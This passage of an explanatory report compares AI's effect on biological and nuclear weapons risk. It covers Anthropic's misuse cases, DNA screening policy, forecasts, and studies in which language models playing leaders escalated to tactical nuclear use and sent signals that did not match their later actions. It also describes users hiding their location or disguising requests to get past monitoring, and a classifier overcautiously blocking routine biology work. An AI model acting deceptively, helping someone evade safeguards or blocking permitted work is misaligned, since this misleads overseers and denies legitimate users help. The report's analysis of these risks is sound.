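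Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons program. The pathogens Anthropic discussed are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious. Military institutes, including American ones, study infectious diseases to protect troops. To judge a case, he would want to know the scientist's publication record, the institution's affiliations, who paid for the work, and whether other evidence pointed to an active weapons program in that country. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same help that American and European scientists get.

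Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber stated as fact something that Anthropic said it did not know, though he may have relied on other knowledge of these countries' programs. Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in a banned country has to hide it to use Claude, whether they work on vaccines or weapons. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but scientists also keep unpublished work secret for ordinary reasons.

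Anthropic anticipates the objection that a scientist may be innocent, and argues that this doesn't settle whether the project is dangerous. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet bioweapons program believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them its overall purpose. The precedent is real, but it can make any state-funded biology look suspicious, so it is a better reason to examine a project closely than to conclude that it is dangerous.

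For now, companies decide for themselves how to treat such cases. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that they are in the uncomfortable position of making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, who signed the June letter on DNA screening, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. Gounder quotes him as adding that no US policy requires anyone to assess advanced models for biological risks to national security. Representative Greg Casar said the country was counting on companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," Common Dreams reported. He was assuming that the cases involved such weapons.

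### Hacking leaves clearer evidence

Anthropic's evidence about hacking is much stronger, because it includes victims. A group that appears to work for Russian intelligence used Claude in operations against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took emails from at least eight organizations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals who also used Claude stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it online to press for a ransom, so their intent was clear without expert interpretation.

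The cases on conventional weapons are clearer than those on biology. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. None of the five biology cases includes anything like a weapons test.

Nobody has publicly tied a biological attack to help from an AI model. Volz notes that examples of biological misuse have generally come from research settings rather than the real world. That record is reassuring, but less so than a similar record for hacking would be, because victims of hackers often find out within days or weeks, while a secret biological project could run for years before anyone outside it noticed.

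Anthropic wrote that it knew of no private company that had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. OpenAI and Google have written at length about their tests and safeguards, but neither appears to have published comparable cases from its own users. They may have found no such cases, or may have reported them only to governments.

### What a company can't see

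The five cases can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic picked them for being notable and its 30-day search covered only activity linked to certain state institutions. The search would not have found a lone novice asking about a known pathogen. The cases are therefore relevant to what AI might add to state programs, but they provide almost no evidence about the disturbed loners in Amodei's argument.

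Anthropic also knows only about the users it catches. It argues that more sophisticated users are better at making their requests look harmless, so the most capable ones are probably the hardest to find. Users it refuses can still ask elsewhere. In the first case, the blocked request went to another company's model, and Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't reveal which model or whether it answered.

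Company monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) singles out open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities, as a concern. It quotes a proposal to let only legitimate scientists use the datasets most prone to misuse, but warns that such limits could slow research.

Companies also can't see how people use copies of their closed models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models, a practice called illicit distillation. A model trained this way doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and in Anthropic's own experiments, such a model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the collected answers contained little biology.

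A user's intentions are the hardest thing for a company to determine, even when it can read every message. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them want to cause harm. A classifier that flags 90% of the harmful users and 1% of the others would flag nine dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. Human investigators can narrow the list with information about accounts and institutions, as Anthropic did. But after investigating five cases in detail, Anthropic still couldn't determine what the scientists wanted.

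### The cost of caution

This uncertainty burdens the many harmless people a classifier flags. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifier sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model.

Rob Patro, a computational biologist, was one of the first people Fable's safeguards blocked. Patro maintains a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and wanted help rewriting it in a different programming language. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that the safeguards immediately rejected the detailed request and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The job was to translate existing software, so it is hard to see what danger the block averted.

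An anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (2026) that the safeguards stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework. The biologist objected more to the fact that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify such restrictions. To judge the company's standards, the biologist checked one of its biology benchmarks that outsiders can examine and reported several apparent errors, including a question about which human organ a dataset came from when the genes in it were from a mouse.

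That benchmark measures skill at analyzing biological data, so its flaws are only weak evidence that the confidential tests for weapons risk are also flawed. The biologist also had not checked every question thoroughly. But the demand for evidence that others can examine is reasonable. Anthropic can't publish its most sensitive questions, since some of them might help an attacker, but it could let more independent experts inspect them in private.

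Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch," according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic explained in August that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This is a fair defense of a temporary block, because biologists could still use the older models they had been using in May, and everyone else got the new one sooner.

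On August 7 Anthropic replaced the classifier with one trained on more detailed rules about harmless uses. In the company's own tests, the new classifier rerouted 85% fewer questions to a weaker model. Most of the benefit went to students, medical staff and people with everyday health questions.

The 85% figure counts all rerouted questions, whether or not they were rerouted by mistake. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the remaining 15% are harmless, or how many dangerous questions the new classifier misses. It reported only that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so the revision gave little help to the scientists who could do the most good with Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development."

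Opus 5 is also the model that wrote the grant application in the third case. Sending a question to Opus 5 lowers the quality of the help, but a skilled scientist can still get a lot of help from it.

Anthropic's longer-term answer is to check who its users are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards. After the five cases, the company concluded that programs like this are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. Weber also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers.

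Verification would spare many biologists the false alarms, but it wouldn't establish their intent. The people in the five cases seem to have been real scientists, several of them backed by real institutions, so they might well have passed a check of their qualifications. A rule based on country or links to the state would have excluded them. If Koblentz's caution is justified, such a rule would also exclude many scientists who are only trying to develop vaccines and medicines.

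## How biological and nuclear weapons differ, and what AI changes for each

The biggest of several differences between nuclear and biological weapons is how easily inspectors can track their ingredients. Nuclear inspectors can measure stocks of uranium, even if they can't tell what its owners intend to do with it. Biological weapons have no single required ingredient that inspectors could track in the same way.

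| Point of comparison | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Expertise |
| Facilities and cost | Large specialized plants, usually billions of dollars | Anything from a small laboratory to a program employing thousands |
| Secrecy of the knowledge | Basic physics is public, weapon designs are classified | Most research is published |
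| Civilian use of the same skills | Fairly narrow, mainly power and medicine | Very wide, including medicine, farming and food |
| Visibility to inspectors | Material can be counted, and plants are hard to hide | A weapons laboratory can look like any other |
| Speed and spread of harm | Immediate and centered on the target, with fallout beyond it | Days or weeks, and possibly worldwide if the agent is contagious |
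| Control after release | The explosion doesn't spread by itself | Nobody can recall a contagious agent |
| Attribution | Quick for a missile, slower for a smuggled bomb | Slow and often uncertain |
| Deterrence | Strong between states | Weaker, especially against groups that hope to stay hidden |
| Main treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections | Biological Weapons Convention, with no verification |

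Most of the work of building a first nuclear weapon is producing the uranium or plutonium. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80% of that went to the sites that produced these materials, according to *Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of US nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%.

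Modern enrichment plants are smaller and easier to conceal than those of the 1940s. Iran built two in secret, but outsiders exposed both before they began enriching uranium. A biological weapons program is even easier to hide than a nuclear one because its equipment and its staff's skills have many civilian uses. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program inside a civilian organization that also did pharmaceutical work.

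### Harm, blame and treaties

A nuclear explosion kills most of its victims at once, and nobody can reduce the blast after the bomb goes off. A contagious disease starts small, which gives health services time to respond, but it can also cross borders before anyone notices it. A pandemic is therefore a greater danger than a single bomb, but it may not be a greater danger than a war between nuclear powers.

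Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Satellites and radar can trace a missile to its launch site, and debris from a smuggled bomb can help identify where its material came from. An outbreak is harder to trace, and it may not be an attack at all. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters took more than eight years.

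Governments can also try to deter attackers by making an attack less likely to achieve anything. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with better attribution. Axios reports that RAND's list of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks also treats public health preparedness as deterrence. Good hospitals and fast vaccines might discourage a government with a military aim. They would probably do less to discourage someone who just wants to kill, though they would still save lives.

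The nuclear and biological weapons treaties differ most in how they verify compliance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of legitimate companies.

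Nuclear inspections don't guarantee compliance. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But nuclear inspectors can at least measure nuclear material, while a biological inspector who found equipment for growing microbes and a freezer of pathogens would still have to work out what the staff intended to do with them.

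Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even "dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." That shared interest makes an agreement easier to reach, though it doesn't help detect cheating.

### Why knowledge matters more in biology

The central argument for worrying more about AI in biology is that a lack of knowledge limits biological attackers more than nuclear ones. A model can supply knowledge but not uranium, so it removes more of the obstacles to a biological attack than to a nuclear one.

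An experiment in the 1960s supports the nuclear half of this claim. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists, who had recent doctorates but no weapons experience, to design a nuclear bomb without access to secrets. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Trained people could therefore already get much of the necessary knowledge from a library, sixty years before they could ask a chatbot. (They were still physicists, and nobody asked them to build the bomb.)

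The claim is often put too simply, as if help with knowledge did nothing for a nuclear attacker. If every step must succeed, a model that doubles the chance of one step doubles the chance of the whole, whatever the weapon. The real difference is in how high the total can go. Some invented figures show this:

| Invented case | Gets materials | Has the knowledge | Has the practical skill | Succeeds |
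|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, no model | 0.01% | 50% | 40% | 0.002% |
| Nuclear, model supplies all knowledge | 0.01% | 100% | 40% | 0.004% |
| Biological, no model | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Biological, model supplies all knowledge | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The AI model doubles the nuclear attacker's chance of success, but this adds only 0.002 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for the biological attacker. Even a model that also supplied perfect practical skill couldn't raise the nuclear attacker's chance above 0.01%, because the attacker would still need fissile material.

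### Does practical skill limit both?

The objection to this argument is that practical skill limits both kinds of attacker, and that a model can't supply much of it. The best-known version for nuclear weapons comes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists who interviewed American weapons designers. They argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designers depend on judgment they gain from experience and pass on in person. If a generation of designers retired without successors, some of their knowledge would disappear even if every document survived.

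Later programs give some support to this view. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but Britain took more than five years to build its own bomb after deciding to do so in 1947. Libya bought centrifuges and weapon designs from a Pakistani-led smuggling network, and much of the equipment was still in crates when Libya gave up its program in 2003. Money, politics and management also slowed these programs, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't explain all of the delays.

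Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the same point about biology in an account of the Soviet anthrax plant. If both fields need hands-on skill, AI should add less to biological risk than the simple argument implies. If only 1% of biological attackers in the invented example had the skill, instead of 10%, a model that supplied all the knowledge would raise the average attacker's chance of success from 0.05% to 0.5%. This gain is a tenth as large as before, but still more than 200 times the nuclear gain.

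So the objection is a good reason to lower the estimate of biological risk, but a much weaker reason to think it is as low as nuclear risk. With these figures, biological risk would remain higher unless fewer than about one in 22,000 biological attackers had the skill. Nobody knows the true figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but we can be fairly confident that biological risk is higher as long as bomb material remains far harder to get than biological supplies.

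Knowledge isn't necessarily the main barrier in biology. The beginners in Active Site's study often lacked hands-on skill as well as a sound plan, and access to models didn't help more of them finish. The evidence for the comparison with nuclear weapons is stronger than the evidence that current models make a biological attack much easier.

If a government or a corrupt insider handed over the material, the chance of success in the invented nuclear case would rise from 0.002% to 20% without a model and 40% with one. Knowledge would then matter a great deal, which is a good reason to keep models from giving nuclear weapons advice even though uranium is hard to get. Governments that want to produce their own material could also use engineering help, and they have the staff and money to act on it.

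### Guarding uranium and screening DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is biology's closest equivalent to controlling fissile material. An AI model can write a DNA sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls the purchase of synthetic DNA a point "where digital ideas become physical reality."

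The resemblance is limited, though. Few organizations can make bomb-grade uranium, and most of them belong to governments. Nuclear guards mostly have to stop material from leaving. DNA sellers are private companies that routinely ship DNA to ordinary laboratories, so they must find a rare dangerous order among many harmless ones. Pathogens also occur in nature, unlike bomb-grade uranium.

Nuclear security also has weaknesses. Governments hold more than a thousand metric tons of highly enriched uranium, and some guard it less well than others. A bomb needs only kilograms, but no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough for one.

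Amodei cites a test by MIT researchers in which 36 of 38 DNA sellers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history. Many people's arguments about AI rely on sellers to screen out such orders. The researchers understood screening well, however, so the result doesn't show how sellers would treat a less expert customer.

It also doesn't show that 36 buyers could have started a pandemic, because they would still have had to turn the DNA into a virus, and most of Active Site's beginners failed to do that.

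Much of the problem is commercial. Jason Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a seller that skips it may win the business. Gammack heads the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies and has an interest in making screening a legal requirement, but his account is convincing because the same incentive would exist in any industry with voluntary safety checks.

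### What US law now requires

Screening of nucleic acid synthesis in the United States began as a private effort. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies had software for voluntary screening by the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A year later, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

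The replacement policy arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the tabletop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with NIST-verified software, confirm who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

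It is much stricter than the 2024 framework, which relied largely on sellers to vouch for themselves. NIST will set the standards and test both the software and the suppliers. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy's main weakness is that it covers only federally funded buyers. Companies, private laboratories and individuals can buy DNA without following it. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy misses many of the people Amodei worries about. Many of the buyers it does cover are among the easiest to trace. Nothing requires sellers to screen everyone, though they may choose to because it is simpler.

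*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports three specialists' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

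Only Congress can extend the federal rule to every seller. Several measures were under way in 2026:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Requires sellers to screen orders and customers | In the Senate |
| H.R. 10197 | Aims to make DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign trade more secure | In a House committee |
| H.R. 3029 | Supports research on screening standards | Passed the House, now in the Senate |
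| California's AB 1864 | Sets rules for makers and sellers in the state | Enacted on September 30 |

Cotton and Klobuchar's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening. Cotton introduced the bill on January 29 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists audits and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations.

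H.R. 10197 was introduced in the House on August 31, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists it as being with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which starts in January. The June letter asked for a law within the current session, which now looks very unlikely.

H.R. 3029 has advanced further, perhaps because it requires less. It reached the Senate on July 21, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. The bill authorizes NIST to do research and bring government and industry together to work on standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Better standards would help, but the committee's summary doesn't mention any requirement that sellers follow them.

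California passed its own law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The May version of the bill would have barred companies from selling tabletop DNA synthesis machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). If the final law kept that wording, it relies on a standard that the federal government replaced five weeks after the bill became law. Gammack wants a single national rule partly to avoid such mismatches.

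Even a national rule would leave foreign DNA sellers for their own governments to regulate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread anyway, because foreign companies will want to keep selling to the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on rules. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than half a century, but no similar body exists for DNA.

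### How AI companies treat nuclear risk

Not all of the largest AI companies still treat nuclear weapons as being as great a danger as biological ones. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moves nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories, which cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's conditions for formal tracking.

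Anthropic's thresholds likewise leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the company considers more constrained by access to materials. Google DeepMind puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category, but that doesn't show that it considers them equally likely.

A company can forbid its models to help build nuclear weapons without running a full program of tests for that risk. Amodei writes that Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, includes a firm ban on helping to produce nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

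Anthropic also built a safety classifier for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The company needed the government's help because so much nuclear weapons knowledge is secret. A private company can hire virologists to write hard questions about viruses, but it can't lawfully collect bomb designs to test whether its model can reproduce them.

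NNSA specialists tested Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about topics such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to train the classifier. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests and that the company had begun using it on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

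The 96% figure comes from tests, not actual attempts at misuse, and nearly all real questions about nuclear science are innocent. But the project shows an advantage of secrecy. The government already knows which nuclear details matter most and has kept many of them secret, so a model is less likely to have learned them. Biologists have published far more of what someone planning a biological attack might want to know.

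Secrecy also makes the companies' judgments hard to check. Outsiders who can't see the NNSA's results can't tell whether models give little nuclear help or whether the government has unpublished evidence that they give more. The absence of a nuclear threshold is therefore weak evidence about what the models can do.

### The other nuclear route

The scarcity of uranium protects against terrorists, but not against the nine countries that already have nuclear weapons, which together own about 12,000 warheads. AI could make nuclear war more likely without helping anyone build a bomb, by changing what leaders believe, how fast they decide, or how safe they think their weapons are.

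Early warning is the most familiar example. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

A good AI system might have spotted the mistake by comparing the satellite data with other sources, or it might have repeated the error with more confidence. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train such a system on, so developers must rely on simulations and tests. Officers who see it perform well for years may stop questioning it, and an officer in Petrov's position would then have less reason to hesitate before trusting a false alarm.

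In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself. It does much less about a leader who has ten minutes to decide and relies on an AI summary of events. That leader would still control the decision, but the model would have shaped nearly everything they knew about the situation.

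### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that it could strike back after an attack, so countries hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. If AI could find these weapons by combining satellite images, sonar and other data, an enemy might hope to destroy them all in a first strike.

Small improvements in finding weapons could matter a lot. Suppose a country has ten hidden launchers and an enemy has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, at least one launcher survives 65% of the time. If the enemy's chance rises to 99%, at least one survives only about 10% of the time. (Real chances aren't independent, since one new sensor could expose several launchers at once.)

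Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND discussed this danger with nuclear and AI specialists for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They concluded that AI could be destabilizing even if it can't find every weapon, because a government that fears for its arsenal may build more weapons, spread them out, or plan to fire them sooner. They also thought AI might make war less likely, for example by giving governments more accurate information about each other.

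Countries can respond with decoys, quieter submarines and better concealment, and AI can help with these too. The oceans are also very large, and a model can't detect a signal that no sensor picks up. A sudden loss of all hidden weapons therefore seems unlikely soon. Fear of such a loss is more plausible, and it could be dangerous even if mistaken.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. On each turn, the models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

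In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. The models also sent signals that didn't match their later actions, so an opponent that relied on those signals could be caught off guard.

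These results are a good reason not to let such models make nuclear decisions, but they are weak evidence about how likely a war is. The models were given only a written scenario, and their choices had no real consequences. A model may treat the exercise as a game to win, or imitate the many stories in which crises end in war. Payne's models played only each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been more careful in the same crises.

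An earlier paper, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in an imaginary US-Chinese crisis. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behavior changed with details of the instructions. That sensitivity may be the more practical worry, because it is hard in an emergency to trust an adviser whose recommendation depends on how an aide phrases the question.

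### Two different rankings

In his January essay, Amodei ranks biology first only among the ways individuals and small groups could use AI to cause destruction, not among all threats of mass death. He writes that people should also worry, and "likely substantially more so," about larger and more established actors, such as governments, using AI to seize or wield power.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked sunlight and crops failed. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so the estimate could be much too high. But even a small fraction of it would be many times the death toll of COVID-19.

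One can therefore consistently think that AI adds more to the danger from biological terrorists than from nuclear ones, and that war between nuclear states is still the greater threat to humanity. AI companies have more influence over terrorists' access to help than over how states use AI in their nuclear forces. They can block questions about a virus, but they can't decide what Russia or China does, and they have only limited influence over the United States.

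## Forecasts and surveys that put numbers on both risks

There have been too few biological catastrophes and nuclear wars to calculate the chance of either from past cases, so researchers ask people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for both risks, usually by surveying subject specialists and superforecasters (people who predicted political and economic events unusually well in past tournaments).

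### What AI adds to biological risk

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (Half of the group gave a figure at or above the median, and half at or below it.)

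The participants then gave new estimates for 13 imagined advances in AI. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect a model that good until after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team.

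The 1.5% figure is a poor estimate of today's risk. After o3's result, the institute surveyed 77 forecasters for its study of the Active Site trial, and their median for 2028 was still 0.3%. The event was even slightly broader this time, since $1 trillion in damage also counted. The new respondents may have given the test score less weight than the earlier ones did. Or the earlier ones may have treated the score as a sign of much wider progress, and would have wanted to see that progress before raising their estimates.

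The experts in the earlier study also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and made their safeguards harder to defeat, and major economies required DNA sellers to screen orders and customers. The experts therefore expected these two protections to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Neither is fully in place, since companies still publish powerful open-weight models and the new US screening policy covers only federally funded buyers.

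### Predicting the Active Site trial

The 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) also predicted how many beginners in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

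The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the basics are to learn. But they were arguably the closest on how much models help, since their median predictions imply that models would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

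Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell modestly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the trial had too few successes, only nine, to justify a large change.

The institute then asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. It probably didn't rise fivefold partly because the event includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, who need less help from a model. For example, if beginners accounted for a third of the 0.3% (an invented share), multiplying their part by five would give a total of 0.7%.

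Few of the forecasters expect a result like that soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with access to AI models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Active Site appears to have run a trial this autumn that could soon test the first prediction.

### The survey of 272 AI experts

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland got much higher numbers when they asked about broader dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries, who rated 24 AI risks over the five years to September 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

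On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that "dangerous capabilities" in AI would lead to catastrophe if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate was 12%. The estimates for "weapons and cyberattacks" were almost the same, at 21% and 12%.

Neither category is a forecast about biology. Dangerous capabilities include deception, political manipulation and AI systems that copy themselves, and the other category covers malware and autonomous weapons. The categories overlap, so their figures can't be added together. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Axios used the 12% figures in an article about leaders' fear of a killer pathogen. It explained that biological weapons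 were only part of the category, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the figures for a 12% chance of an engineered plague.

The numbers also look too high. Even assuming protective measures, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including AI that exposes people to toxic content. They had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, and many people probably hesitate to give any level almost no points. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that experts rated only risks in their own fields.

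The survey may be more useful for comparing how much experts worry about different risks. When the experts each picked their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

Deliberate misuse ranked lower in a May and June 2026 survey about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked what might cause the first AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often named critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked below these, alongside transport accidents.

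### Estimates of nuclear catastrophe

The institute's main nuclear study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate of its probability was 5% among 110 nuclear specialists, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The specialists disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

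Most of this risk comes from wars between countries. Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, by a small margin. The closest question to nuclear terrorism was whether a non-state group would acquire a nuclear weapon by 2030. The median specialist gave this a 1% chance and the median superforecaster 0.3%, and the group would then still have to use the weapon.

The study is also relevant to the fear that AI could weaken deterrence by finding hidden weapons. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if submarines that carry nuclear missiles became easier to detect, and the median forecast didn't change. That is some evidence against this being a major danger, although "easier to detect" falls far short of an enemy finding every submarine at once.

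A newer survey asked about any use of nuclear weapons in a conflict. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, questioned strategists and specialists in long-term trends in the fall of 2025 for *Welcome to 2036* (2026). IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 78% expected no such use within a decade. This doesn't mean that they saw a 22% chance of it. If every respondent had put the chance at 20%, all of them could have said they expected no use, and the survey would have reported 100%.

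### Converting the estimates to yearly rates

The formula r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) converts P, the total probability over n years, into r, the yearly rate. It assumes that the danger is the same every year.

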